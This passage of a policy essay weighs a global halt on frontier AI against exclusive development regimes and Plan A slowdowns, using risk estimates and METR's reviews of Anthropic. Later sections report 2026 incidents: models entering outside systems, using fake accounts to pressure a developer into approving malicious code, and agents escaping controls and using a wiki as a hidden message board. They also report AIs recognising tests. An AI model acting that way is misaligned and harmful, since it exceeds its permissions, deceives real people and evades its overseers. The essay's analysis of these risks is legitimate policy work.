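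The Toda Peace Institute similarly objects that universal membership is only a distant hope in Amodei's plan for a coalition, although an engineered disease or an uncontrolled AI would harm people whether or not their governments belonged. It also doubts that a system that leaves out much of the world could be verifiable or legitimate. Amodei wants the whole world to join eventually, but he also wants staying outside to become less and less attractive, which puts pressure on states that had no part in writing the coalition's standards.

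### What an exception could achieve

A country can benefit from AI without having the right to build it. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that a scientific discovery costs little or nothing to share once somebody has made it. Belfield suggests that a central project could let people in participating countries use its models remotely, or transfer the models to licensed organisations, much as one enrichment plant can supply fuel to many nuclear power stations.

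However, some of these benefits do not require an exception to the halt. MAGIC is expected to produce medical and scientific advances from specialised systems first, and MIRI's draft agreement would also allow much of that work. Only the later gains, from general-purpose AI more capable than today's, require someone to advance the frontier.

Concentrating frontier work would make it easier to watch. Belfield argues that a joint project would find it harder than a national one to hide a training run, because its members would have to tell each other the run's timing, length and compute use. They could pass some of this information to rival states to reassure them. MAGIC's staff would supervise every frontier run from the start and could abort one that showed dangerous abilities. This is an advantage over a race between many laboratories, but not over a halt, which would leave no frontier project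 to supervise.

Permitted states would also have a strong reason to police everyone else, since each violation would erode their advantage. Forethought expects the United States to find its project attractive partly because it would entrench American dominance. A halt would offer the states that enforce it safety, but no advantage over other states.

The prize could distort permitted states' judgement, though, leading them to call foreign research dangerous when it was merely competitive. Excluded states would have more to gain from catching up in secret. Belfield acknowledges that chip controls encourage smuggling, domestic chipmaking and algorithms that need less compute, but thinks that smuggling has been fairly limited and that a domestic supply chain is years or decades away.

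Safety research may need frontier models. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive in significant ways. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

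This is a good argument for having built the present models, but it does not show that anyone needs to build the next ones, because researchers could keep studying existing models during a halt. A defender of the exception could reply that methods that work on today's models may fail on stronger ones, and that researchers will discover this only by building slightly stronger models. That would justify small steps by a cautious project such as MAGIC, but it is a much weaker reason for the enormous training runs that Forethought proposes.

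A protected lead could also give developers time to be cautious. Anthropic fears that in a close race with China, companies would release models without proper safety work and governments would hesitate to regulate them. A developer 18 months ahead could pause for up to 18 months before a rival that kept going caught up. But someone would have to decide to use the lead to pause. In the scenario Anthropic hopes for in 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is still growing, so nobody has used much of it for that.

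A ban that held everyone else back would give the permitted developer more time, because its rivals would not be catching up. But that developer could then also stop without losing its lead, so the competitive reason for exempting it weakens as the ban becomes more effective. Defenders of the exemption would then have to rely on the benefits of new models and the needs of safety research.

### Why not stop too?

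Hausenloy and colleagues describe their aim as "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship". Their proposed consortium, MAGIC, would stop if it could not prove its systems safe. They expect controllable general-purpose systems to create enormous economic value. But they do not compare MAGIC with a moratorium that also bound the consortium, or address whether governments would accept any moratorium.

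Belfield's paper ranks the allied project above corporate and national ones on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, and last on feasibility. It does not compare the project with a halt, so it does not show which would be better. Forethought compares its coalition with an American government project, regulated private companies and a project led by the United Nations, but also leaves out a halt. Forethought thinks even a few months' pause could be hugely valuable once AI begins to improve itself very quickly, but the coalition's project would decide when to pause.

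In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), two MIRI researchers who favour a global halt, compare one with a US national project that races to develop advanced AI and control it worldwide, a scenario they based partly on Amodei's writing. They accept that such a project could apply safeguards centrally and limit the spread of dangerous models, and they rate the risk of misuse as low under both arrangements. They rate the risks of war and of losing control of AI as high under the project and low under a halt. They also rate the risk of locking the world into a harmful political order as high under the project and moderate under a halt. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they concern an American race for dominance. MAGIC might do considerably better, because it would have no rival to beat and would be obliged to stop.

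Amodei, who gives the fullest answer of any proponent, wrote in September 2026 that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The second concern applies only if those powers would keep building, so it is a reason for democracies not to stop alone, but it does not count against a halt that China also observes.

By December Amodei was prepared to consider a global halt. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reported that he opposed an American pause unless it was part of a global one that included China. He called the chance of China's joining "very low" but thought it worth trying. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that he also wanted the freeze to be verifiable. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major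 Powers* (2026) added that he doubted such an agreement would last and preferred broader measures such as national regulation, chip export controls and limits on distillation. His case for a democratic lead over a universal halt now depends largely on his doubts that China would join and that an agreement would last.

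## Two positions that reject both: slow everyone down, or do not stop

Some people who don't want to protect an American lead share Amodei's doubt that a halt would last, and they would slow every country down rather than stop any of them. Others object to a halt because they fear that it would succeed and that nobody would ever lift it. They think the world would then be poorer and perhaps less free, and that people would keep dying of diseases that better AI could have cured.

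### A slowdown that rivals could check

The most detailed plan for a slowdown is *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if governments do nothing and in 2040 if they follow Plan A, the group's preferred course. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Thomas Larsen, who led the work, wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

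Plan A begins with a halt. An American president proposes a deal in 2029, and China accepts, partly because it is behind and would gain from a deal that keeps the two countries level (Alexander, 2026, *Introducing Plan A*). *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a summary that quotes the scenario at length, describes a deliberately crude first year. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, each country sends inspectors to the other, and all new training stops while technicians fit devices that can confirm it has stopped. Most other countries then join, and training resumes in 2030.

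Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director, described what should happen next in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Companies would publish how they train their models and what values they put into them, but keep customers' conversations private. Outsiders could then spot dangerous practices, and companies in other countries could catch up. Kokotajlo sees it as a benefit that others could catch up. He rejects an exclusive regime on principle because he thinks it would be terrible for a few chief executives or one president to control the best AI. Each government would regulate its own companies, with no world regulator.

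Under Plan A, governments would jointly raise a common limit on AI capability, then stop again in the mid-2030s, when AIs matched top human experts in every field. Developers would not have to trust these AIs completely, because they would keep them in guarded data centres and have AIs from other companies watch them. Vast numbers of these AIs would work on alignment. If nobody had solved alignment by 2040, the pause could continue indefinitely. Plan A could end as a halt, but at a much higher level of capability than MIRI would allow.

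Plan A would spread frontier AI more widely than an exclusive regime, though far from equally. According to Hamamoto, the United States would have 35% of the world's compute and robots, China 20%, and everyone else 45%, most of it in nuclear powers and countries with data centres or chip factories. By 2035 each American adult would receive a dividend of about $1 million a year, while people elsewhere would receive an average of $9,000. The scenario calls the gap "a concession to political reality". Alexander, who helped with the writing but speaks only for himself, describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

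The dividends also depend on the economy growing by about 50% in a single year, which James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, considers close to fantasy. The argument for slowing down doesn't depend on such growth, but voters might find the plan less appealing without it.

Building more chips throughout the slowdown also risks creating a compute overhang, a stock of computing power that would allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities if the deal broke down. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates that the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build better AIs, about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2040, an explosion that would once have taken a year might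 take less than a day.

Kokotajlo proposes making the growth reversible. Each country would either give its rival a switch to disable its new data centres or build them where the rival could destroy them with little loss of life. America's data centres might be in Mongolia and China's in Canada. If this worked and the deal later collapsed, both countries would be left with roughly as many chips as they had before it. But they would keep what they had learned, and a country that broke the deal could immediately use published methods that regulators had judged too dangerous.

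### Why the same forecasters do not recommend a halt

The scenario also includes a shutdown, Plan S, in which a president declares that "what we need is for nobody to build god". China agrees to a moratorium. By the end of 2030, the agreement covers 99% of the world's AI compute and every advanced chip factory, and AI research has become as taboo for computer scientists as human cloning is for biologists.

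| | Plan A | Plan S |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | Stops for about a year, then resumes under a shared limit | Stops for at least a few years, perhaps indefinitely |
| Existing models | People keep using them | People keep using them |
| Research into better methods | Continues in public, under regulation | Governments ban it |
| Who works on alignment | People and AIs as capable as top human experts | People and existing AIs |
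| How it ends | Developers move carefully towards superintelligence from about 2040 | No fixed end, though the scenario's writers expect a collapse |

The AI Futures Project prefers Plan A mainly because it expects even a well-run Plan S to fall apart within about a decade. Developers would then resume the race having learned less about safety than they would have under Plan A.

This reasoning assumes that more capable AIs would greatly speed up alignment research. Kokotajlo thinks a decade would probably be too short for people working without AI help. But he finds it plausible that researchers could solve alignment in a few years if they had a billion honest, human-level AIs that thought 100 times as fast as people. The difficulty is getting honest AIs. Plan A would start with AIs that developers could contain but not fully trust, and use them to produce more trustworthy successors.

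Nate Soares of MIRI expects this to fail. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes him as saying that people working on alignment with AIs would probably converge on wrong answers. Soares thinks the honest answer is likely to be that nobody should use anything like present methods to build superintelligence, and that people would push ahead regardless. Even so, he calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, and thinks it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

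Hamamoto reports that the scenario's writers are sympathetic to Plan S and concede that it "might be better than Plan A". They also accept that a shutdown is simpler, and so harder for well-meaning regulators with little expertise to get wrong. They think the choice depends on how long a US-China deal would last and how hard alignment is.

Their published estimates do not settle the choice. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, puts the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI at 72% if governments attempt Plan A and 25% if companies race at nearly full speed. His table has no figures for Plan S. Suppose that a halt would remove the risk entirely if it held, but would lead back to the race and its 75% risk if it collapsed. The halt would then be safer than Plan A only if it had at least a 63% chance of holding. That is a demanding condition, but nobody has shown that a halt could not meet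 it. Lifland describes his figures as rough guesses, and a more optimistic estimate for Plan A or a more pessimistic one for the race would raise the threshold.

### The danger of continued research

Supporters of a halt also object that under Plan A, researchers would keep looking for better training methods and publishing what they found. One of them might discover a method that needed very little compute. Inspectors can find a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, but would have little hope of finding a dangerous project run on a university's computers.

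Even without a sudden discovery, steady progress could have the same effect. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year. Ten more years at that rate would cut it by a factor of about 59,000. A model that had needed as much compute as Grok 4 would then need less than 10^22 FLOP, which MIRI's draft would let anyone use without approval. Plan S assumes that a research ban would make progress at least ten times slower. At a tenth of the usual pace, ten years would cut the compute needed by only a factor of three.

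Plan A would also slow this kind of progress, though by less. Regulators would steer companies towards larger training runs and away from new algorithms, because they can switch off a data centre but cannot take back an idea once it has spread. Compulsory publication should help too, since a company has less reason to pay for research that its competitors can copy at once. But many researchers like to publish, and AI advanced for years through results that companies and universities published freely. Most of the slowing would therefore have to come from regulators, who would need to judge which of many small improvements were dangerous.

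Some critics would restrict advanced research to a small group with security clearances, including American and Chinese officials who would monitor each other's laboratories. That would keep a powerful method from the public, but both governments would have it, and either could run it in secret on a modest number of chips. Publishing research also lets outsiders check a company's safety claims.

On cheap methods alone, a halt has the advantage over Plan A because it tries to prevent their discovery, while Plan A mostly tries to manage them. That advantage depends on governments being able to enforce a ban on research, which Scher himself called one of the weak points of MIRI's plan.

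### Would a halt require a tyranny?

Everyone in the dispute over Plans A and S would welcome a halt that lasted until superintelligence was safe. In September 2023, two researchers argued against such a halt. Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that enforcing a worldwide ban would require something like a global government, which would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Belrose considered such tyranny a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.

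Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett at MIRI) worried more about how long a pause would last. In *The Possibility of an Indefinite AI Pause*, he pointed out that scientists and governments soon lifted some moratoriums, such as the 1974 one on recombinant DNA research, but turned others, such as those on human cloning, into lasting bans. People who campaigned for a pause without saying when it should end might get a permanent one. He was unsure about a brief pause but thought an indefinite one would probably do more harm than good.

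The two arguments support each other. As chips and algorithms improve, a dangerous project needs less equipment, so the authorities have to watch smaller computers and more people each year. If they must do this everywhere, no country remains outside their reach to shelter dissidents or show that another way of life is possible. A worldwide dictatorship would have no rivals that could defeat it in war or overtake it, as an ordinary one does. Alexander, on the other side of the debate, accepts part of this argument. He thinks some measures that require little sacrifice could slow the spread of dangerous AI, but stopping it entirely might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general slowdown of economic progress.

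MIRI replies that the present course concentrates power more than a halt would, since a handful of people could end up controlling a superintelligence. Under a halt, governments would have wider powers of inspection, but nobody would have a superintelligence to rule with. Kokotajlo's comparison with nuclear weapons supports this reply. Nuclear weapons are of little use in domestic politics, so a president cannot easily use them to become a dictator. A superintelligence would be useful for nearly everything, including winning elections and replacing soldiers who might refuse an order.

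This is a strong reply to anyone who prefers the race, and it also works against an exclusive regime, since the permitted state would have the most capable AI. It is a weaker defence of a permanent halt. Under MIRI's draft, an American or Chinese government that had come to value the monitoring for other reasons could use its veto to keep it in place, insisting that alignment was still unsolved. The draft does not set up a world government, and a single tyranny is less likely because two rivals would share the enforcement. But both governments could still use the same powers against their own citizens. A fixed date for renewal, or limits on what officials could do with the data they collected, would partly answer the objection without giving up the halt.

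Barnett has since moved further from the idea of a pause, and in 2025 co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all paid work. Its essay *The Future of AI Is Already Written* (2025) argued that full automation is inevitable, so people can only hasten it or wait for others to do it. That claim fits poorly with the earlier fear of a pause that never ends, because if nobody can stop a technology, governments could not ban it forever.

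### What a delay would cost

About 60 million people die each year, many from illnesses that a superintelligence might cure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to draw attention to the dangers of AI, considers these deaths in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will die without a major medical advance.

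The argument counts only people who already exist. Suppose they have 40 more years to live on average, and that a safe superintelligence would raise that to 1,400, roughly what people could expect if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Building it would then raise their life expectancy unless the chance of catastrophe were above about 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is about 40.

That figure compares building now with never building. Most supporters of a halt want to build later, if at all, so the case for a halt depends on whether a delay would reduce the risk enough to justify the deaths during it. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If 8% of those alive today died during a ten-year delay, 92% would live to benefit. If building now carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, each person has an 80% chance of reaching the good outcome. The delay would improve that chance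 only if it brought the risk below 13%, because 92% of 87% is about 80%.

The same arithmetic can support a long slowdown. On Lifland's estimates, a person has a 25% chance of avoiding an AI takeover if companies race. Under Plan A the chance is 72%, or about 66% after allowing for deaths during a ten-year delay. Anyone who accepts those estimates should want the delay even if they care only about people alive today. But a 50-year halt is much harder to justify this way. If half of today's population died while waiting, even eliminating a 20% risk would not make up for those deaths.

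Bostrom's models account for the pace of safety research, the quality of later life and a preference for earlier benefits. For many values of these factors, the best course is to reach the threshold of superintelligence quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. This course is closer to Plan A's stop at the level of human experts than to a halt today, though Plan A would approach that level more slowly and stay there longer. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

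The answer changes if future generations count. Extinction would prevent the lives of everyone who might otherwise be born, possibly for millions of years, and a delay of a few decades is tiny compared with that loss. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimated that, for someone who wants to maximise total welfare, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The later paper deliberately sets such considerations aside. A person who gives even modest weight to future people will accept a much longer halt than its models suggest, unless they think a halt would bring permanent tyranny or stagnation.

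A halt would also forgo economic growth. Alexander warns that stopping technological progress has historically been "one of the worst possible bets", with results that include poverty and early death. But a halt on frontier AI would not stop all technological progress. Kokotajlo thinks that AI would transform the world over 20 years as much as the internet did, even if its abilities never advanced beyond those of July 2026, and MIRI's draft would allow new medical systems.

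Alexander weighs the delay against other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which a safe superintelligence might help prevent. The longer the world waits, the more these risks add up, while each further year of alignment research may do less good. He thinks this justifies waiting for decades at most.

### What each position does to the comparison

If a slowdown like Plan A is workable, it competes with both regimes. Under Buchanan and Keohane's condition of comparative benefit, it would call an exclusive regime into question, because several countries could approach the frontier under rules that their rivals could check. It would also count against a halt for anyone who thinks better AI is the quickest route to solving alignment. But it would not be easy to bring about. Hamamoto reports that Plan A's own writers put the chance that governments will adopt it at 3 to 15%,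 and the chance that the race will continue at 25 to 50%.

Plan A would not be much easier to adopt than a halt, since both start with an agreement between the United States and China, a count of the world's chips and a stop to new training. Anyone who rejects a halt because China would never sign has to explain why China would sign Plan A. The best answer is that Plan A offers China growth and access to American research as well as safety. Once training had stopped, governments would still have to decide whether to restart it, but they could decide with better evidence than anyone has now.

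In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested that the United States might start with rules for its own companies and seek an international deal afterwards. Those rules could include a temporary pause or a minimum share of compute for safety research.

The tyranny objection could also rule a halt out of the comparison. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, a halt that could survive only through serious human rights violations would not be minimally morally acceptable, so an exclusive regime could not lose its legitimacy by comparison with it. But a risk that officials will abuse their powers is not yet a violation, and every institution with inspection powers carries some such risk. To exclude a halt on this ground, a critic would have to show that abuse was almost unavoidable and that an exclusive regime could manage with much less surveillance.

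The harm from delay affects how beneficial a halt would be, not whether it is morally acceptable. It is also a reason against any exclusive regime that would build slowly, such as MAGIC, and for one that would build fast, such as Forethought's.

Someone who rejects a halt for this reason need not support either kind of exclusive regime. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) examines a model in which private companies build advanced AI under government regulation and investors around the world can buy their shares. People in countries without a frontier company could then share in the gains, and no treaty would forbid their own companies to build. But they would have little control over the risk, and the value of their shares would depend on whether the company's home government respected foreign owners' rights.

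## Is equal restraint safer?

Governments that rejected both a slowdown and an open race would still have to choose between stopping everyone and exempting a few, and either choice would leave some danger. Under an exclusive regime, the permitted builders might lose control of their AI or use it to dominate others. An excluded state or company might break the ban and build with fewer precautions. Exclusion could also lead to war if a state attacked the permitted project before its owners gained an overwhelming advantage.

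Under a halt, somebody might run a covert project, or the agreement might collapse and restart the race. Even a successful halt might end, and developers who resumed would face any risks researchers had not yet removed.

A covert laboratory threatens both regimes. A permitted builder would be ahead of the laboratory and might use its stronger AI to find it or defend against it, while under a halt nobody would have a stronger AI to use. But a permitted builder would also keep producing stronger models that spies could steal, whereas a thief during a halt could get nothing much better than the models that already exist.

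It is also hard to say which arrangement makes war more likely. Barnett and Scher consider a scenario in which countries slow each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage, and they rate its risk of war as high. A nuclear power excluded from building would have similar reasons to threaten a permitted project. Under a halt, no rival would be about to pull ahead, but members might still bomb the data centre of a state that refused to join.

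### How often could a halt fail and still be safer?

A simple example with illustrative numbers can combine most of these risks. Suppose that under an exclusive regime the permitted builders have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over the life of their project. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that an outsider breaks the ban, and a 30% chance of catastrophe if one does, so the risk from outsiders is 1.5%. If the two risks are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.90 × 0.985, or about 11.4%.

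Now suppose that a halt fails with probability x, through a covert project or a collapse, and that failure carries the same 30% risk. If the halt holds, later building carries a 2% risk. The total risk is 0.30x + 0.02(1 − x). On these numbers, a halt is the safer choice if x is less than about one third, which keeps the total below 11.4%.

If the permitted builders carry a risk of only 2%, the exclusive regime's total risk falls to about 3.5%, and the halt is safer only if its chance of failing is below about 5%, almost the same as the chance that an outsider breaks the ban. The halt has to be that reliable because these builders are already as safe as anyone would be after a halt, so waiting gains nothing.

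The result also depends on how much safer building becomes during the halt. The last two columns give the highest chance of failure at which the halt is still safer:

| Risk from permitted builders | Later building carries 2% risk | Later building carries 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | Halt is never safer |
| 5% | 16% | Halt is never safer |
| 10% | 33% | 7% |
| 20% | 69% | 56% |

A halt mostly postpones the risk if researchers learn nothing during it. The example also leaves out war. If exclusion added a separate 3% risk of catastrophic war and the halt added none, the threshold in the original case would rise from 33% to about 43%.

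The comparison therefore depends mainly on how safe the permitted builders are and how likely a halt is to fail. The chance of failure depends partly on whether inspectors could find covert projects and whether governments would keep their word. There is more direct evidence about the builders, because the companies that would probably do the work are already building frontier AI.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

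In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic assessed whether its own models could cause a catastrophe. It argued that it was very unlikely to have missed severe, widespread misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from faults it knew about. It acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than it believed. A blog post on ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

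METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based partly on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

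The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the assessment. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Even so, the reviewers' reasoning is a serious problem for an exclusive regime. If a developer is safe mainly because its models are weak, it will become less safe as it makes them stronger, which is what a permitted project is meant to do.

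In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on an earlier model, agreeing that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. But METR would probably have rejected that conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence that the model could not do the research in important fields.

That reassurance is becoming harder to find. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that the catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models of 15 July, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

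Outsiders also see only part of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A permitted project would have the same reason for secrecy, since publishing its methods would make the ban on outsiders harder to enforce. Excluded states would then have to take the project's safety largely on trust.

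The problem extends beyond Anthropic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also covered Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR judged that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it robust against serious attempts to stop it. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

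A "low" rating for one set of models is not directly comparable with a percentage for a whole project. Ten generations of models would carry a combined risk of almost 10% if each carried an independent 1% risk, but about 2% if each carried 0.2%. Either 1% or 0.2% could reasonably count as low for a single generation. At 1%, though, a halt could fail about a third of the time and still be as safe as letting a few states build, while at 0.2% it could fail only about 5% of the time. METR's reviews also cover only what AI systems might do against their developers' wishes, not the risk that a permitted government would deliberately use a reliable system to dominate other countries.

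### Incidents in which models left their test environments

In 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions on the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic disclosed three of the cases in July. It found the fourth, which happened in January, only in August, while collecting records for METR. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious.

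In August, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from a security test in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

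*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI escaped their controls in May and soon reached the internet. By July they were breaking into other companies' systems, which OpenAI disclosed at the end of the month. A METR investigation in August found that the events were much worse than OpenAI had first implied. OpenAI's agents had also taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working on tasks. OpenAI seemed to have known about this for months before the public did, Moody wrote in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026). By the end of September, METR's president had testified about the incidents at a US Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

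None of these incidents was a catastrophe. The Claude models were also running without the security safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models, so customers might not see the same behaviour. Staff on a permitted project would be more likely to see it, because they would often have to test new models before adding safeguards.

People disagree about what caused the incidents. Moody objects to calling the agents "rogue" because the word treats software as a person and obscures other important issues. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic at first told Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later withdrew that claim. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness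 to do harm to complete a narrow task.

If poor security alone explained these incidents, a single well-guarded project with no competitors could avoid most of them, which would favour an exclusive regime. Choosing a better builder does less to fix faults in the models, because every developer uses similar training methods. Anthropic attributes the incidents to both causes, so a careful permitted project would probably do better than today's companies but still would not be safe.

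These incidents also show that a halt would not remove the danger from existing models. People would keep using them, including some that can already break into computer systems. A halt would, however, stop developers from adding to the danger with more capable models.

### What experts think the risk is

Experts' estimates of the overall chance of an AI catastrophe range from small to near certain. Most respondents to the 2023 survey of AI researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction below 10%, while MIRI's researchers expect catastrophe. Amodei's and Yoshua Bengio's estimates lie between the two. Scher and colleagues note that Bengio, a Turing Award winner, put the chance of catastrophe at 20% in 2023.

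In the example, a 20% risk from permitted builders would make a halt the safer choice even if it failed two times in three. The case for a halt is stronger if, as MIRI believes, a careful project is almost as dangerous as a race. Attempting a halt would then be worthwhile even if it would probably collapse, because a collapse would leave the world little worse off than the exclusive regime would have.

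However, none of these estimates is for a careful project. The closest available figure is Lifland's for Plan A, which implies a 28% chance of an AI takeover. If that figure is right, a permitted builder is unlikely to get the risk down to 2%. Building after a halt is also unlikely to be that safe, unless the halt had led to a much better understanding of alignment.

Better measurements would help, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for telling whether an AI might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra also thinks it is hard to set a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months, because AI that improves itself might suddenly become powerful enough to overthrow governments.

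A permitted builder therefore can't yet show that its risk is 2% rather than 10%. An observer who thinks the two figures are equally likely would use their average, 6%, and should prefer a halt if the halt's chance of failing is below about 19%.

### Compute overhang

Opponents of a halt argue that, like Plan A, it could build up a compute overhang that would make its failure more dangerous. If the halt collapsed, developers could combine several years of improvements in chips and training methods in a single training run. Without a halt, they would probably have built several intermediate models and could have learned from the problems with each.

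The size of the jump depends on what a halt restricts. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year during a five-year halt, making it 32 times as large. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, they would add a factor of 243, and the combined effect would be equivalent to almost 8,000 times as much compute. A research ban that slowed algorithmic progress to a tenth of its usual pace would reduce that multiple to about 55, and freezing the chip stock as well would reduce it to less than two.

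A halt that limited only the size of training runs would therefore be the worst design, because the overhang would keep growing and stronger models could still appear below the limit. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their own proposed limit to be more capable than they are now, perhaps much more, by the time any agreement takes effect. Their research ban would then slow these gains, but their draft would still allow some overhang because people could keep making and using chips.

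Even a moderate overhang could matter. The AI Futures Project estimates that a hundredfold increase in compute would shorten an intelligence explosion from a year to about two weeks, leaving governments little time to respond. In the original example, if the overhang raised the risk after a failed halt from 30% to 50%, the halt would be safer only if its chance of failure was below about one fifth, down from one third.

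Supporters of a halt can reply that an overhang is much less dangerous if the halt ends by agreement. Governments could raise the compute limit in small steps and test the models at each step, so that developers never used all the spare chips at once. This would not help if the agreement collapsed, because nobody would enforce the steps.

Continued building might not be gradual either. Anthropic acknowledges in its risk assessment that models' abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale. Forethought's project would deliberately carry out training runs several times larger than would otherwise happen. An exclusive regime would also leave excluded states with chips for ordinary uses, which they could use for training if the ban broke down. The regime would have an overhang too, though probably a smaller one than a halt's, because the permitted builders would be using the best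 chips and methods as they appeared.

Postponing a halt could also make it harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely AI will be speeding up its own development, chips will have spread more widely, and more companies will be able to make them. If governments tried an exclusive regime first, they could find it harder to stop the permitted builder when they wanted to.

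### Safety research without new frontier models

The risk that remains after a halt depends on what researchers can learn during it. Amodei's argument that researchers need capable models to study has some support even from people who worry about building them. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), written for colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger thought most models of the time were "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.

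Scher and colleagues share that worry. They expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in more advanced systems, when humanity could not recover from a failure. Defenders of the exception can see this as a reason to build stronger models and find the problems early, while supporters of a halt can see it as a reason not to experiment with such models. Building in small steps is a sensible compromise only if warning signs appear before a failure becomes irreversible and developers can recognise them. METR's difficulty in measuring current models is a reason to doubt that developers can recognise the signs.

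Researchers still have a lot to learn from the models they already have. After the British test, the AI Security Institute and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, they disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the newer models noticing the test. That is a central question in alignment, and researchers could study it during a halt. Cotra mainly recommends that companies and outside investigators produce far more public evidence about how AI systems behave and how well companies control them. That would not require a new frontier model either.

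The answers might not apply to stronger models, but the permitted builder has the same problem and would have to repeat the work for each generation. A halt would at least give researchers time to finish before the next model appeared. Companies can also slow down on their own. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training after the incidents to improve safety.

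In an October reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei also argued that a company can raise safety standards across the industry much more effectively if it has one of the best models. This may justify building responsibly in a competitive market, but it gives little support to a single permitted project, which would have no frontier competitors to influence. It could apply to several companies building inside a coalition such as the one Amodei proposes.

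The strongest reason to use better models in safety research is that they might speed it up. Barnett and Scher admit that a halt might need decades of research before anyone could be confident that building was safe. The longer a halt lasts, the more likely it is to fail. If the chance of failure were 2% a year, it would reach 18% after ten years and about a third, the limit in the original example, after 20. Researchers working without stronger AI would then have about two decades to bring the risk of building down to 2%. A permitted builder might get there sooner by using stronger AI, if it could trust the AI's work.

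## Is equal restraint fairer?

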